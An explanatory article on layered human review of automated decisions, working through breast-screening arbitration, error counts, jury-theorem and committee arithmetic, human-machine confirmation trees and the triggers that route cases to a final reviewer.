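# Layered human review of automated decisions: final arbiters, expert panels and error rates

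## How layered review works and what it is meant to achieve

In layered human review, a decision passes through several human checks before it takes effect. The decision often begins as an *automated assessment*, meaning a model's score, classification or recommendation about a person or case. Hospitals, courts, employers, research funders, drug regulators and benefits agencies use some version of this kind of review. Many also let one person overrule both the model and a group of experts who have already looked at the case.

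### One mammogram, three readings

The British health service invites women from the age of 50 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers normally look at the images, and each recommends either *recall* for further tests or a return to routine screening. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced the start of EDITH, a very large trial that tests whether software can take over part of this work. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes one arm of the trial, in which an AI tool replaces the second reader. If the human and the tool disagree, the images go to *arbitration*, where a further expert or a panel of experts reviews them and makes the final decision.

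If the human reader sees nothing wrong in a woman's breast-screening images but the software marks a cluster of bright specks, the case goes to arbiters. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, re-created this procedure with the records of 50,000 women. Their arbiters worked in pairs, looking first at the woman's current images and any from her previous screening, then at the first reader's notes and the software's marks. If the pair find the same specks, unchanged, in images from three years earlier, they may well send her back to routine screening.

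That woman's case passed through three *tiers*. A tier is a stage of review that can confirm, change or pass on the decision of the stage before it. The power to change something is essential. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes an External Advisory Group that the exams regulator Ofqual set up in 2020 when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The group was not a tier because it had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

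An *expert panel* is a group of qualified reviewers whose judgements are combined by vote, average or discussion. A *final arbiter* is the person or small group whose decision stands even when the panel or the model disagrees. An *override* is a decision by a later tier that reverses an earlier one.

The English guidance *Breast screening* allows each service to arbitrate with a third reader or with a small consensus panel. A reader who arbitrates alone must work at consultant level, and the service's director must approve arbiters and review their results every year.

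### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, though the real share is under 1%. Two readers look at every mammogram, and either can provisionally recall a woman. They flag 9 of the 10 women with cancer and 99 of the 990 without. An arbiter then reviews all 108 flagged cases, correctly clearing 79 women without cancer and wrongly clearing one who has it.

| | Before the arbiter | After the arbiter |
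|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer, recalled (true positives) | 9 | 8 |
| Women with cancer, cleared (false negatives) | 1 | 2 |
| Healthy women, recalled (false positives) | 99 | 20 |
| Healthy women, cleared (true negatives) | 891 | 970 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |

A *false positive* is a case that the process flags but should have cleared. A *false negative* is one that it clears but should have flagged. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that the process flags, here 9 of 10 and then 8 of 10. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it clears.

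The arbiter reduced total errors from 100 to 22. Of her 80 overrides, 79 corrected a wrong decision, so her *override accuracy* was about 99%. The other override raised the number of missed cancers from one to two. Her work is an improvement only if sparing 79 healthy women a recall justifies missing one more cancer, and counting errors can't settle that. Any claim that an arbiter "reduces errors" needs to specify which errors and how much weight each type is given.

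The arbiter in this example also could not have raised sensitivity above 90%, because both readers missed one cancer and that case never reached her. According to the English guidance, real arbiters can likewise raise specificity but not the sensitivity of the original reading. This limit depends on which cases reach the arbiter, regardless of skill. Screening services use arbitration to protect specificity. According to ECIBC, the European Commission's initiative on breast cancer, recalling every woman whom either reader flags necessarily lowers specificity, and arbitration or discussion between the readers can limit the reduction.

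### Every case, disputed cases, or appeals

What an arbiter can correct therefore depends on what sends a case to her. There are three basic arrangements.

In the *every-case* arrangement, nothing takes effect until the arbiter has decided it. She can catch errors in both directions, even when the model and all the experts agree. But in the example she would have to read 1,000 sets of images to find 100 errors, and her attention might not last. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off. The literature it surveys contains repeated warnings that review of each output becomes sign-off when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently.

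In the *disputes-only* arrangement, the arbiter sees a case only when earlier reviewers disagree. If both readers flagged 30 of the 108 women above, the arbiter would see the other 78, and the 30 agreed recalls would go ahead without arbitration. The arbiter has a light load of hard cases, but doesn't see the mistakes that earlier reviewers agree on. Some English screening services arbitrate every recall, agreed or not, which gives the arbiter more cases than the disputes-only arrangement but fewer than the every-case one.

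In the *appeals-only* arrangement, the decision takes effect and the arbiter reviews it only if the affected person objects. European data protection law includes a right to obtain human intervention in certain automated decisions, though Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that guidance is lacking on how to judge the quality of such after-the-fact review. Appeals catch only the errors that the affected person notices and minds. Applicants may object when a bank wrongly refuses them but will not when it wrongly approves them, and a woman whose cancer was missed does not know there is anything to appeal.

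Writers on AI oversight more often describe the human as in, on or over the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human in the loop has to approve every decision, a human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when a case looks unusual, and a human over the loop sets the system's goals and checks its overall results. "In the loop" matches the every-case arrangement, but the other terms fit badly, because a person over the loop decides no individual case and none of the three roles is to hear appeals. The terms also vary between sources, since in *LAAF* the supervisor on the loop is the one who watches aggregate behaviour. Classifying reviews by what triggers them avoids these problems.

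The difference between reviewing a case and reviewing a system still matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) examines a hiring system in which software transcribes applicants' speech and another module evaluates them. One risk is that the transcription makes more mistakes for some applicants than for others. The design has three layers of oversight. Staff in the real-time layer can ignore the AI evaluation and assess an applicant themselves. Staff in the systemic layer can warn the others or stop the evaluation module. Compliance staff have the same powers and can also propose fixes for unfairness. The systemic and compliance layers may prevent more errors in the long run, but only the real-time staff are a tier in the sense defined above, because only they can change the result for a given applicant.

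### Judging afresh or correcting clear errors

An arbiter can review an earlier decision *afresh* or for *clear error*. In a fresh review, the arbiter works out the right answer and gives the earlier decision no special weight. An arbiter reviewing for clear error overturns the decision only if it was plainly wrong, not if it was merely doubtful. American appeal courts use both standards, deciding questions of law afresh but overturning a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error.

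A skilled arbiter can leave fewer mistakes by judging each case afresh than by reversing only clear errors. Suppose 20 of 100 decisions are wrong. If she judges afresh and reverses 18 of the wrong decisions and 4 of the right ones, 6 errors remain. If she acts only on clear errors, she might reverse 8 wrong decisions and no right ones, which leaves 12 errors.

A weaker arbiter who judges the same 100 decisions afresh reverses 16 of the wrong ones but also 24 of the right ones, raising the number of errors from 20 to 28. Under the clear-error standard, he reverses 7 wrong decisions and 1 right one, leaving 14 errors. The case for deference therefore depends on whether the arbiter judges these cases better than the people he reviews, and his seniority does not establish that.

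A near-perfect record of overrides can mean that the arbiter overrides too seldom. The skilled arbiter's overrides were correct 82% of the time when she judged afresh and 100% of the time when she held back, but holding back left twice as many errors.

In practice, reviewers often work somewhere between the two standards. English screening services can choose *blind reading*, which is designed to produce a fresh judgement. The second reader does not see the first reader's result, though paperwork sometimes reveals it. Warren and colleagues' arbiters looked afresh at the images, then saw the earlier opinions before they decided. In the EDITH arm where AI sorts the mammograms first, the experts know the tool's classification while they read. Each step away from blind reading gives the reviewer more information but makes her opinion less independent.

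### Being right and being consistent

People who call a decision process "reliable" may mean that it gets cases right or that it treats like cases alike. A single arbiter can improve either of these without improving the other.

Suppose a harmless feature shows up on many mammograms, and readers A and B always clear it while reader C always recalls the patient. If a service assigns each case to one of the three at random, it decides two-thirds of these cases correctly, and two women with identical images receive different answers four times in nine. If the service instead makes one reader the final arbiter, identical images receive identical answers, but those answers are all wrong if the arbiter is C and all right if it is A or B. Giving the decision to one person removes the variation between reviewers but applies that person's systematic errors to every case. That person may also decide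 the same case differently on different days. A fixed panel of all three readers, voting by majority, would clear the feature every time, which is both consistent and correct.

Accuracy can also rise while consistency falls. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 50 people for the same reason, 10 of them appeal, and an arbiter reverses all 10 refusals. The number of wrong refusals falls from 50 to 40, but the agency now treats the 10 people who appealed differently from the 40 who didn't, even though their cases are the same.

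Warren and colleagues' study partly illustrates the distinction. The human readers at its two centres performed differently before arbitration. Arbitration removed the gap between the centres, but it also raised specificity and lowered sensitivity at both, which meant fewer false positives and more missed cases. The centres became consistent only in a loose sense, because two centres can clear the same share of healthy women and still disagree about individual women.

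### What else review is for

Accuracy is one aim among several. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers may want a human to fill in an automated process. The familiar one is the *corrective* role, which covers factual error, a rule that gives the wrong result in an unusual situation, and systematic bias. A human may also provide resilience in an emergency, give reasons that make a decision legitimate, protect the dignity of the person affected, or take the liability and blame. The remaining roles are to stand in for other people or for human values, to slow the process down, to preserve a job, and to link the system with its users. They stress that a regulator may want a human present regardless of performance, or even if the human makes it somewhat worse.

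The EDPS sets a stricter standard, calling oversight "meaningful" only when a person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. A reviewer who signs and is accountable for every decision but improves none would fail that standard, though she could still fill several of the nine roles. Neither usage is wrong, but evidence that a reviewer fills one role is not evidence that she fills another.

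Two of these other aims recur wherever there is a final arbiter. One is *accountability*, which means that someone is identifiable, must explain the decision, and can face consequences for it. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* gives the example of Diana, a bank manager in Kuala Lumpur whom regulators hold responsible when a lending model wrongly approves or declines an application. A panel has no single person who is responsible in this way. Diana can also question the model and correct its output, but naming someone as responsible for a decision does not guarantee that they can do either.

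Crootof and colleagues recount the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, and nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition, *tracing*, that would have revealed the problem. It requires that the person who answers for a system's behaviour understood it and was able to influence it.

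The other recurring aim is *contestability*, meaning that the affected person can challenge the decision. This requires an explanation as well as access to an arbiter. The EDPS holds that organisations must explain an automated decision well enough for the person to understand it, have it reviewed and challenge it. An arbiter can serve this aim well even if she rarely changes an outcome, but might not serve it at all if she corrects hundreds of errors a year without telling the people affected.

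### The question

Accuracy justifies giving an accountable arbiter the final say only if she does better than a panel would have done on the same cases, with the same information, counting both kinds of error. Almost any competent extra reader will catch some of the first reader's mistakes, so an improvement after an arbiter's review proves little. The arbiter brings another look at the case, the authority to overrule everyone else, and personal answerability for the result, while an additional panel member would bring only another look.

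## The arithmetic of panels, sequential approval and a final arbiter

Another look at a case helps only if the second person is sometimes right where the first was wrong. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much extra people help when a group decides by majority vote. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, set out his result with the five assumptions it needs:

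1. There are two possible answers, and exactly one is correct.
2. Before anyone votes, each answer is equally likely to be the correct one.
3. Every voter has the same probability *p* of being right.
4. The voters are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.
5. The group adopts the answer that most of its members choose.

Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy toward 100% if *p* is above 50%, and lowers it toward zero if *p* is below 50%. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

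If each of three voters is right with probability p, all three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). When p is 80%, these probabilities are 51.2% and 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. With five such voters, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases, and Grofman and colleagues note that with thirteen the figure exceeds 99%.

Real panels are most likely to violate the assumption that their members err independently. Experts who share their training and look at the same image often miss the same things, and such *correlated errors* make each extra vote less useful. For a panel of three or five, the relevant claim is that larger groups do better. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* calls that claim controversial, along with the separate claim that huge groups are infallible.

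Equal ability among voters matters less. Grofman and colleagues show that if abilities spread symmetrically around an average, that average can be used as *p*. Adding weaker members can also raise a group's accuracy, but only if the newcomers are right more than half the time on average.

### When all must agree, or one is enough

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives. Suppose an "80% accurate" expert has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. A majority of three such experts then reaches 89.6% for both, but many organisations instead require everyone's approval or let any one person approve.

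In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Sah and Stiglitz analysed how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. In a *hierarchy*, a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, it goes ahead as soon as anyone approves it. If each of *n* reviewers independently approves a given kind of proposal with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability pⁿ and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

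In screening, the decision that needs approval is the flag. Three readers who are each 80% accurate produce very different results under different rules:

| What it takes to flag a case | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, working alone | 80% | 80% |
| All three readers (hierarchy) | 51.2% | 99.2% |
| Any two of the three (majority) | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Any one of the three (polyarchy) | 99.2% | 51.2% |
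| Either of two readers, then the third must confirm | 76.8% | 92.8% |

The hierarchy nearly eliminates false positives but misses almost half of the actual positives. The polyarchy misses very few positives but produces many false ones. Only majority voting makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single reader.

Adding a layer of approval reduces one type of error but increases the other, so it doesn't make a process safer in general. Which error it reduces depends on which decision needs approval. If three officials must all agree before a benefits agency *pays* a claim, the agency will rarely pay an ineligible person but will refuse 48.8% of eligible ones. If all three must agree before it *refuses* a claim, the agency will refuse only 0.8% of eligible people but will pay 48.8% of ineligible ones.

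The last row shows the arrangement from the earlier screening example. Before the arbiter's review, the two readers together have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 64%. After her review, sensitivity is lower than for one reader alone.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, went on to ask how many of a committee's *n* members should have to approve a project. Requiring unanimity gives the same approvals as a hierarchy, and requiring one vote gives the same approvals as a polyarchy. The best requirement depends on how well members judge projects and on a ratio: the share of bad projects times the loss from accepting one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from accepting one. When that ratio is 1 and members are equally prone to both errors, a simple majority is best. If bad projects become more common or more harmful, the ratio rises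 and the committee should require more votes.

Under the formula, majority rule is best for three members who are each 80% accurate when the ratio is between 1/4 and 4. Above 4, the committee should require unanimity, and below 1/4, approval from any one member should be enough. Above 64, even unanimous approval is too weak as evidence, and the committee would do better to reject everything without review.

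In the hypothetical group of 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, there are 99 healthy women for each woman with cancer, so the ratio is 99 times the harm of a needless recall divided by the harm of a missed cancer. The limits on the ratio mean that a two-out-of-three rule is best if missing a cancer is between about 25 and 396 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Someone who thinks it is only 10 times as bad should want all three readers to agree before a recall.

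The structures also differ in how much work they need. A committee of three reads every case three times. A three-level hierarchy stops as soon as one reader clears the case, so it needs only about 1.25 readings per case in this population, where most women are healthy and most first readers clear them. A polyarchy of three needs about 2.43 readings, because it continues until somebody flags the case or all three have cleared it. However, Sah and Stiglitz point out that delay is greatest in a hierarchy, where every approved project must pass through each level in turn, and smallest in a committee, whose members can all work at once.

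The best argument for a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is that it saves labour. The case for either on accuracy is weaker, and *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that both are usually suboptimal for the organisations that use them.

### Putting an arbiter above a panel of three

Suppose that three independent experts, each 80% accurate, have voted on a case, and that a senior arbiter, who is 85% accurate and judges independently of them, could be given the final say. She is more accurate than any one of the experts, but whether her final say improves decisions depends on when she uses it.

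| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The arbiter, in every case | 85.0% |
| Majority of the three experts | 89.6% |
| The three experts if unanimous, otherwise the arbiter | 92.0% |
| Majority of five experts, each 80% accurate | 94.2% |

If she decides every case by her own judgement, the three panel members' work has no effect and the process is only as accurate as she is, at 85%. This is worse than having no arbiter, even though she is the most accurate individual reviewer.

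The arbiter does better by deciding only the cases where the experts disagree. The three experts are unanimously right in 51.2% of all cases and unanimously wrong in 0.8%. They split 2–1 in the other 48%. If the arbiter gets 85% of those splits right, overall accuracy is 51.2% + (48% × 85%), or 92.0%.

To improve on the majority, the arbiter must be right in more than 80% of the splits, because the panel's majority is right in exactly 80% of them. One vote on each side cancels out, which leaves the third vote as the only evidence, so a 2–1 majority is only as reliable as a single expert. Grofman and colleagues give the general result that with equally able, independent voters, the odds that the majority is right depend only on its margin. A 3–0 majority is right 98.5% of the time.

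An arbiter who gets only 70% of the split cases right brings the accuracy of the whole process down to 84.8%. Cases that divide experts are probably harder than average, so his accuracy across all cases could be far higher than 70% and may overstate how well he decides the ones that reach him.

The five-member panel does better still. When the first three experts split, two more join them. Two opposing votes cancel, so the majority of the remaining vote and the two new ones decides the case. That majority is right in 89.6% of the splits, so an arbiter would need to be right that often, not just 80% of the time, to match two ordinary extra experts.

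Adding two experts to the panel takes only slightly more work than adding one arbiter. The process with an arbiter needs 3.48 readings per case on average, because she sees only 48% of cases. The five-person panel needs 3.63 if its members read in turn and stop once three of them agree. The larger panel is therefore 2.2 percentage points more accurate for about 0.15 more readings per case.

A weak reviewer's effect on accuracy also depends on his authority. The final arbiter who lowered accuracy to 84.8% was right on 70% of the splits. If two people who are each 70% accurate instead join the panel and all five vote, accuracy rises from 89.6% to 90.8%. The two extra voters add a little information to the panel's, while a final arbiter of the same ability replaces better information with his own.

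A panel and an arbiter can be combined. If the 85% arbiter decides only the 3–2 splits of a five-member panel, accuracy rises from 94.2% to 95.5%. Her contribution is smaller in this arrangement because only about a quarter of cases split 3–2.

### How much weight each opinion deserves

The rule that the arbiter should decide splits and leave unanimous verdicts alone follows from a more general theorem. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people with a common goal but unequal ability should combine their yes-or-no judgements. One of their examples is a firm whose management consists of the heads of production, marketing and personnel. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the answer. If judgements are independent and both answers are equally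 likely beforehand, the group should hold a weighted vote in which each person's weight is proportional to

log [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ]

where *p* is that person's accuracy.

The fraction in brackets is the person's *odds* of being right. Someone who is 80% accurate is right four times for each time she is wrong, so her odds are 4. An arbiter who is 85% accurate has odds of about 5.67. When independent people agree, their odds multiply, and when they disagree, one side's odds divide the other's, so the group should multiply together the odds of everyone who favours each answer and choose the answer with the larger product. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the procedure a weighted vote. Berend and Sapir write the rule in both forms in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*.

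Three unanimous experts have combined odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The arbiter's odds are only 5.67, so she should defer to them. In a 2–1 split, the majority's net odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4, which is less than 5.67, so she should decide. To justify overruling a unanimous panel, she would need odds above 64, or an accuracy above 98.5%. At that level, she should decide every case herself, without the panel.

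A final arbiter with unlimited authority is therefore best only when the arbiter's odds exceed the product of everyone else's. This can happen in a weak group. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three people who are 55%, 60% and 70% accurate. The first two have combined odds of 1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83, which is below the third person's 2.33, so the third should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, the combined odds of the first two rise to 2.79 and a simple majority is best. Whether the third person should have the final say therefore depends on the other members' accuracy as well as their own.

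In another of their examples, the less accurate members have the last word. Two members of a group are 90% accurate and three are 60% accurate. The best individual gets 90.0% of cases right, and a simple majority of all five gets 87.7%. The optimal weighted vote gets 92.7%. Under it, the two strongest members decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the three weakest decides when they don't. When two equally good experts disagree, their votes cancel, so anyone better than a coin toss can usefully break the tie. An arbiter has to be more accurate than that to usefully overrule the majority on a panel of three, because two of the votes in a 2–1 split cancel and one expert's opinion remains against hers.

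An organisation seldom knows its reviewers' accuracy precisely, but it may not need to. In the worked example, the correct instruction to the arbiter is the same whether she is 81% or 98% accurate. Grofman and colleagues show that, even without a record of correct answers, one can estimate each person's ability from how often he agrees with the majority. This method is reliable only to the extent that people make errors independently, since people who share a mistake would also appear competent.

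### When one error costs more than the other

The rule so far treats the two answers as equally likely and the two errors as equally bad. In practice, positive cases are often rare, and missing one is often worse than a false alarm. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers such situations and shows when the best procedure is a simple majority, a single expert, a weighted vote or a vote deliberately biased towards one answer.

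An arbiter who is considering whether to clear a flagged case can use a simple test. Let *q* be the chance that the case is truly positive, given everything she knows, including the earlier votes. If she clears it, she causes a false negative with probability *q*, so her expected cost is *q* × cost(false negative). If she upholds the flag, she causes a false positive with probability 1 − *q*, so her expected cost is (1 − *q*) × cost(false positive). Clearing is cheaper when

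*q* < cost(false positive) / [cost(false positive) + cost(false negative)].

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the final arbiter should clear any case that is more likely negative than positive. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should clear a case only when its chance of being positive is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. A case with a 90% chance of being negative should then stay flagged, even though the flag is probably wrong.

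The arbiter in the hypothetical screening group cleared 80 flagged women, one of whom had cancer. Together, those overrides pass the test if a missed cancer is less than 79 times as bad as a needless recall. But some of the individual decisions could still be wrong. Perhaps 60 of the women had almost no chance of cancer and the other 20 had a 5% chance each. With a recall threshold of 4.8%, the arbiter was right to clear the 60 and wrong to clear the other 20, even though 19 of those 20 turned out to be healthy.

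To find *q*, the arbiter has to combine the votes with the share of cases that are positive to begin with. In a population where 1% have the disease, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Each flag from an 80% accurate reader multiplies those odds by 4, and each clearance divides them by 4. For readers whose sensitivity and specificity differ, a flag multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and a clearance multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. The arbiter's own opinion, at 85%, counts for a factor of 5.67. The chance of disease then depends on the votes like this:

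| Readers who flag the case | If the arbiter thinks it positive | If the arbiter thinks it negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 78.6% | 10.2% |
| 2 of 3 | 18.6% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.4% | 0.04% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.09% | 0.003% |

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the process should flag a case only when all three readers and the arbiter vote to flag it. An arbiter who doubts a unanimous flag should therefore override it, whereas the arbiter should let it stand when positives and negatives are equally common.

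If a missed case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the arbiter should let unanimous flags stand, because the chance of disease is still 10.2% when she disagrees. She should decide the cases that two readers flagged. If only one reader flagged a case, she should clear it even if she agrees with the flag, because her agreement raises the chance of disease only to 1.4%. She should therefore be able to overrule a two-to-one majority to prevent a recall but not to order one.

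If missing the disease is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the seriousness of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of the disease. The threshold is then 1%, and the arbiter should again decide every split verdict and defer to every unanimous one.

A yes-or-no vote also discards information. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the log-odds approach to inputs other than votes, such as each person's degree of belief. If two readers were nearly certain when they flagged a case and the third cleared it with little confidence, an arbiter who knows this has better grounds for upholding the flag than the 2–1 count alone would give her.

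### A second human to settle disputes with a machine

The same reasoning applies when one of the voters is a model. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study a procedure with two humans and a model. The first human and the model judge the case independently, and their answer stands unless they disagree, in which case the second human decides. The second human is the final arbiter for disputed cases but needn't be senior to the first. At least one human has endorsed every final decision.

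Let *h* be the accuracy of each human and *m* the accuracy of the machine, with all errors independent. The tree gives a correct answer in three situations: the first human and the machine are both right, or the first human is right and the second confirms it against the machine, or the machine is right and the second human sides with it. So

accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

Every case needs one human, and a disputed case needs two. The average number of human judgements per case is

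cost = 2 − [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)],

where the part in square brackets is the probability that the first human and the machine agree.

When each human is 80% accurate, the accuracy formula reduces to 0.64 + 0.32*m*. If the machine is also 80% accurate, the tree is 89.6% accurate, the same as a majority of three humans, because the machine has replaced one human of equal accuracy. The tree then uses 1.32 human judgements per case, against 2.32 for a human majority vote in which the third person only breaks ties. If the machine is 90% accurate, the tree is 92.8% accurate, better than both the machine alone and the human majority.

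That advantage disappears once the machine is more than about 94.1% accurate. With a 97% accurate machine, the tree gets only 95.0% of cases right, because the humans overturn more correct answers than wrong ones. The tree overturns the machine only when both humans disagree with it. By the odds rule, two agreeing humans who are each 80% accurate have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 of being right, or 94.1%, so they shouldn't overrule a machine with better odds. The limit falls quickly with human accuracy. If each human is only 60% accurate, the tree beats the machine only while the machine is less than 69.2% accurate.

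Berger and colleagues then tested the tree on six existing datasets of human and machine judgements. They paired humans who had judged the same case, added the machine's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. They did the same with groups of three humans voting by majority.

| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over a three-person majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 |
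| Skin cancer, ordinary images | 100 | 145 | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 |
| Criminal rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 |
| Geopolitical questions, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical questions, ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 |

The tree was more accurate than the three-person majority in all six datasets and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people. Berger and colleagues set the machine's cut-off between "positive" and "negative" at the value that made the tree most accurate, which could have exaggerated its performance. But the differences remained when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

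The machine alone was also more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. The gains over the human majority therefore came from including the machine, and the humans' answers then reduced those gains. This happened partly because two humans who disagree with the machine are weaker evidence against it than they would be if their errors were independent. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were more closely correlated with each other than with the machine's, so the second human often repeated the first one's mistake.

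The human side of the comparison was also weak in places. Dermatologists judged the skin images, but the other four datasets used people recruited online, who are a poor substitute for a panel of judges or intelligence analysts. A stronger panel would make it harder for the machine to win, but a stronger machine would make it easier, and the ForecastBench comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from June 2024. None of the second humans knew they were settling a dispute, because Berger and colleagues assembled the pairs afterwards. The study therefore measures how well the votes combine, not how a real arbiter would behave when she knows that a colleague and a machine disagree.

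One practical advantage of the tree over a human panel is that an organisation can adjust it. Most models produce a probability, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a flag. If the cut-off is so low that the machine flags everything, one human's flag is enough and the tree becomes a two-person polyarchy. If it is so high that the machine flags nothing, both humans must flag the case and the tree becomes a two-person hierarchy. Cut-offs in between trade missed cases against false alarms, and in every dataset at least one cut-off gave both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than the human majority.

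Berger and colleagues recommend the tree where full automation is unacceptable. They cite public trust, legal requirements, accountability and the risk that a model fails unexpectedly. The last reason concerns accuracy, but a test on existing data may not include such failures. On the cases they had, using the machine without either human would have produced the fewest errors.

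## Which cases reach the final reviewer

The second human in the hybrid confirmation tree can't correct a mistake that the first human and the machine share, because she never sees it. The same limit applies to any reviewer who sees only part of the caseload:

share of errors corrected = share of errors that reach the reviewer × share of those that she corrects.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong. It sends 1,000 decisions to an arbiter, including 200 of the wrong ones. If she corrects 90% of the errors she sees, she fixes 180, or 36% of all the errors. An arbiter who corrected every error she saw would still fix only 40%. If the agency instead sent the first arbiter 400 of the errors, she would fix 72% without any improvement in her judgement.

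The first factor is the share of errors, rather than the share of cases, that reaches the arbiter. This arbiter sees 10% of the decisions but 40% of the errors, because whatever sends cases to her (the *trigger*) picks out errors four times as well as chance would. An agency can easily count the cases it escalates, but to know what share of its errors they contain, it also has to look for errors among the cases it didn't escalate, and few agencies do.

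### Disagreement

When cases go to the arbiter because two reviewers disagree, the share of the first reviewer's errors that reach the arbiter is the chance that the second reviewer is right when the first is wrong. Suppose each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. If they err independently, the second disagrees with 90% of the first one's errors, and the two disagree on 18% of all cases. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's errors, only 50% of those errors reach the arbiter, and the two disagree on 10% of cases. A manager who tracks only the number of disputes might conclude that the reviewers had improved, even though each is still wrong 10% of the time.

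This trigger misses errors on which all the reviewers agree. In the earlier example with three independent experts, these made up under 1% of cases, but the share is larger when errors are correlated. An organisation can reduce it by choosing a second reviewer who makes different mistakes from the first, which is one reason to pair a human with a machine.

### Low confidence or high stakes

Many automated systems attach a confidence score to each answer and send the low-scoring cases to a human. Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases, assigning 70% confidence to 2,000 of them and 97% to the other 8,000, and only the first group goes to the arbiter. If those scores are accurate, the first group contains 600 errors and the second 240, so the arbiter receives 71% of the errors.

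Suppose the model is overconfident, and only 90% of its high-confidence answers are right. The second group then contains 800 errors, and the share of all errors that reaches the arbiter falls to 43%. She sees the same 2,000 cases and the same 600 errors as before, so she could not detect the problem from her own work.

Sending the final reviewer the high-stakes cases avoids relying on the model's confidence, but someone has to define the stakes in advance. A cost threshold would miss cases like one in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. One of its insurers refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio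 syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The watchdog's doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

A programming error can also stop a trigger from sending cases to a reviewer. Another insurer required staff to check any payment claim from a provider with several taxpayer numbers, but its software was misprogrammed and did not send them those claims. In one case the software selected the wrong number itself, treated the provider as outside the insurer's network and denied the claim. The insurer noticed the fault only when the watchdog asked for the file, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other claims.

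### Random sampling

An arbiter who checks a random 2% of decisions will see about 2% of the errors, and only chance determines which ones.

Sampling is good at measuring errors that nobody corrected. The watchdog drew its cases at random from the denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. In 247 of the sampled cases, the insurer had refused *prior authorisation*, meaning approval before treatment. Coding specialists reviewed the files, and doctors reviewed those that depended on medical need. A panel of three doctors had to agree before the watchdog counted a refused service as medically necessary.

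The HHS Office of Inspector General used 247 files to estimate the errors among 12,273 prior authorisation denials from one week, including those that no patient had disputed. It estimated that 13.3% of the denials, or about 1,631, were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Some of these might still have been permissible, because Medicare's guidance did not make clear when insurers could add their own clinical criteria.

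Small samples usually miss rare faults. If a software bug affects one decision in 10,000, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including an affected case. An organisation that already uses another trigger can get more from its sample by drawing it from the cases that trigger did not select.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Appeals bring in information that the other triggers lack, because the affected person often knows something the file omits. But they miss everyone who doesn't appeal and every error in the applicant's favour.

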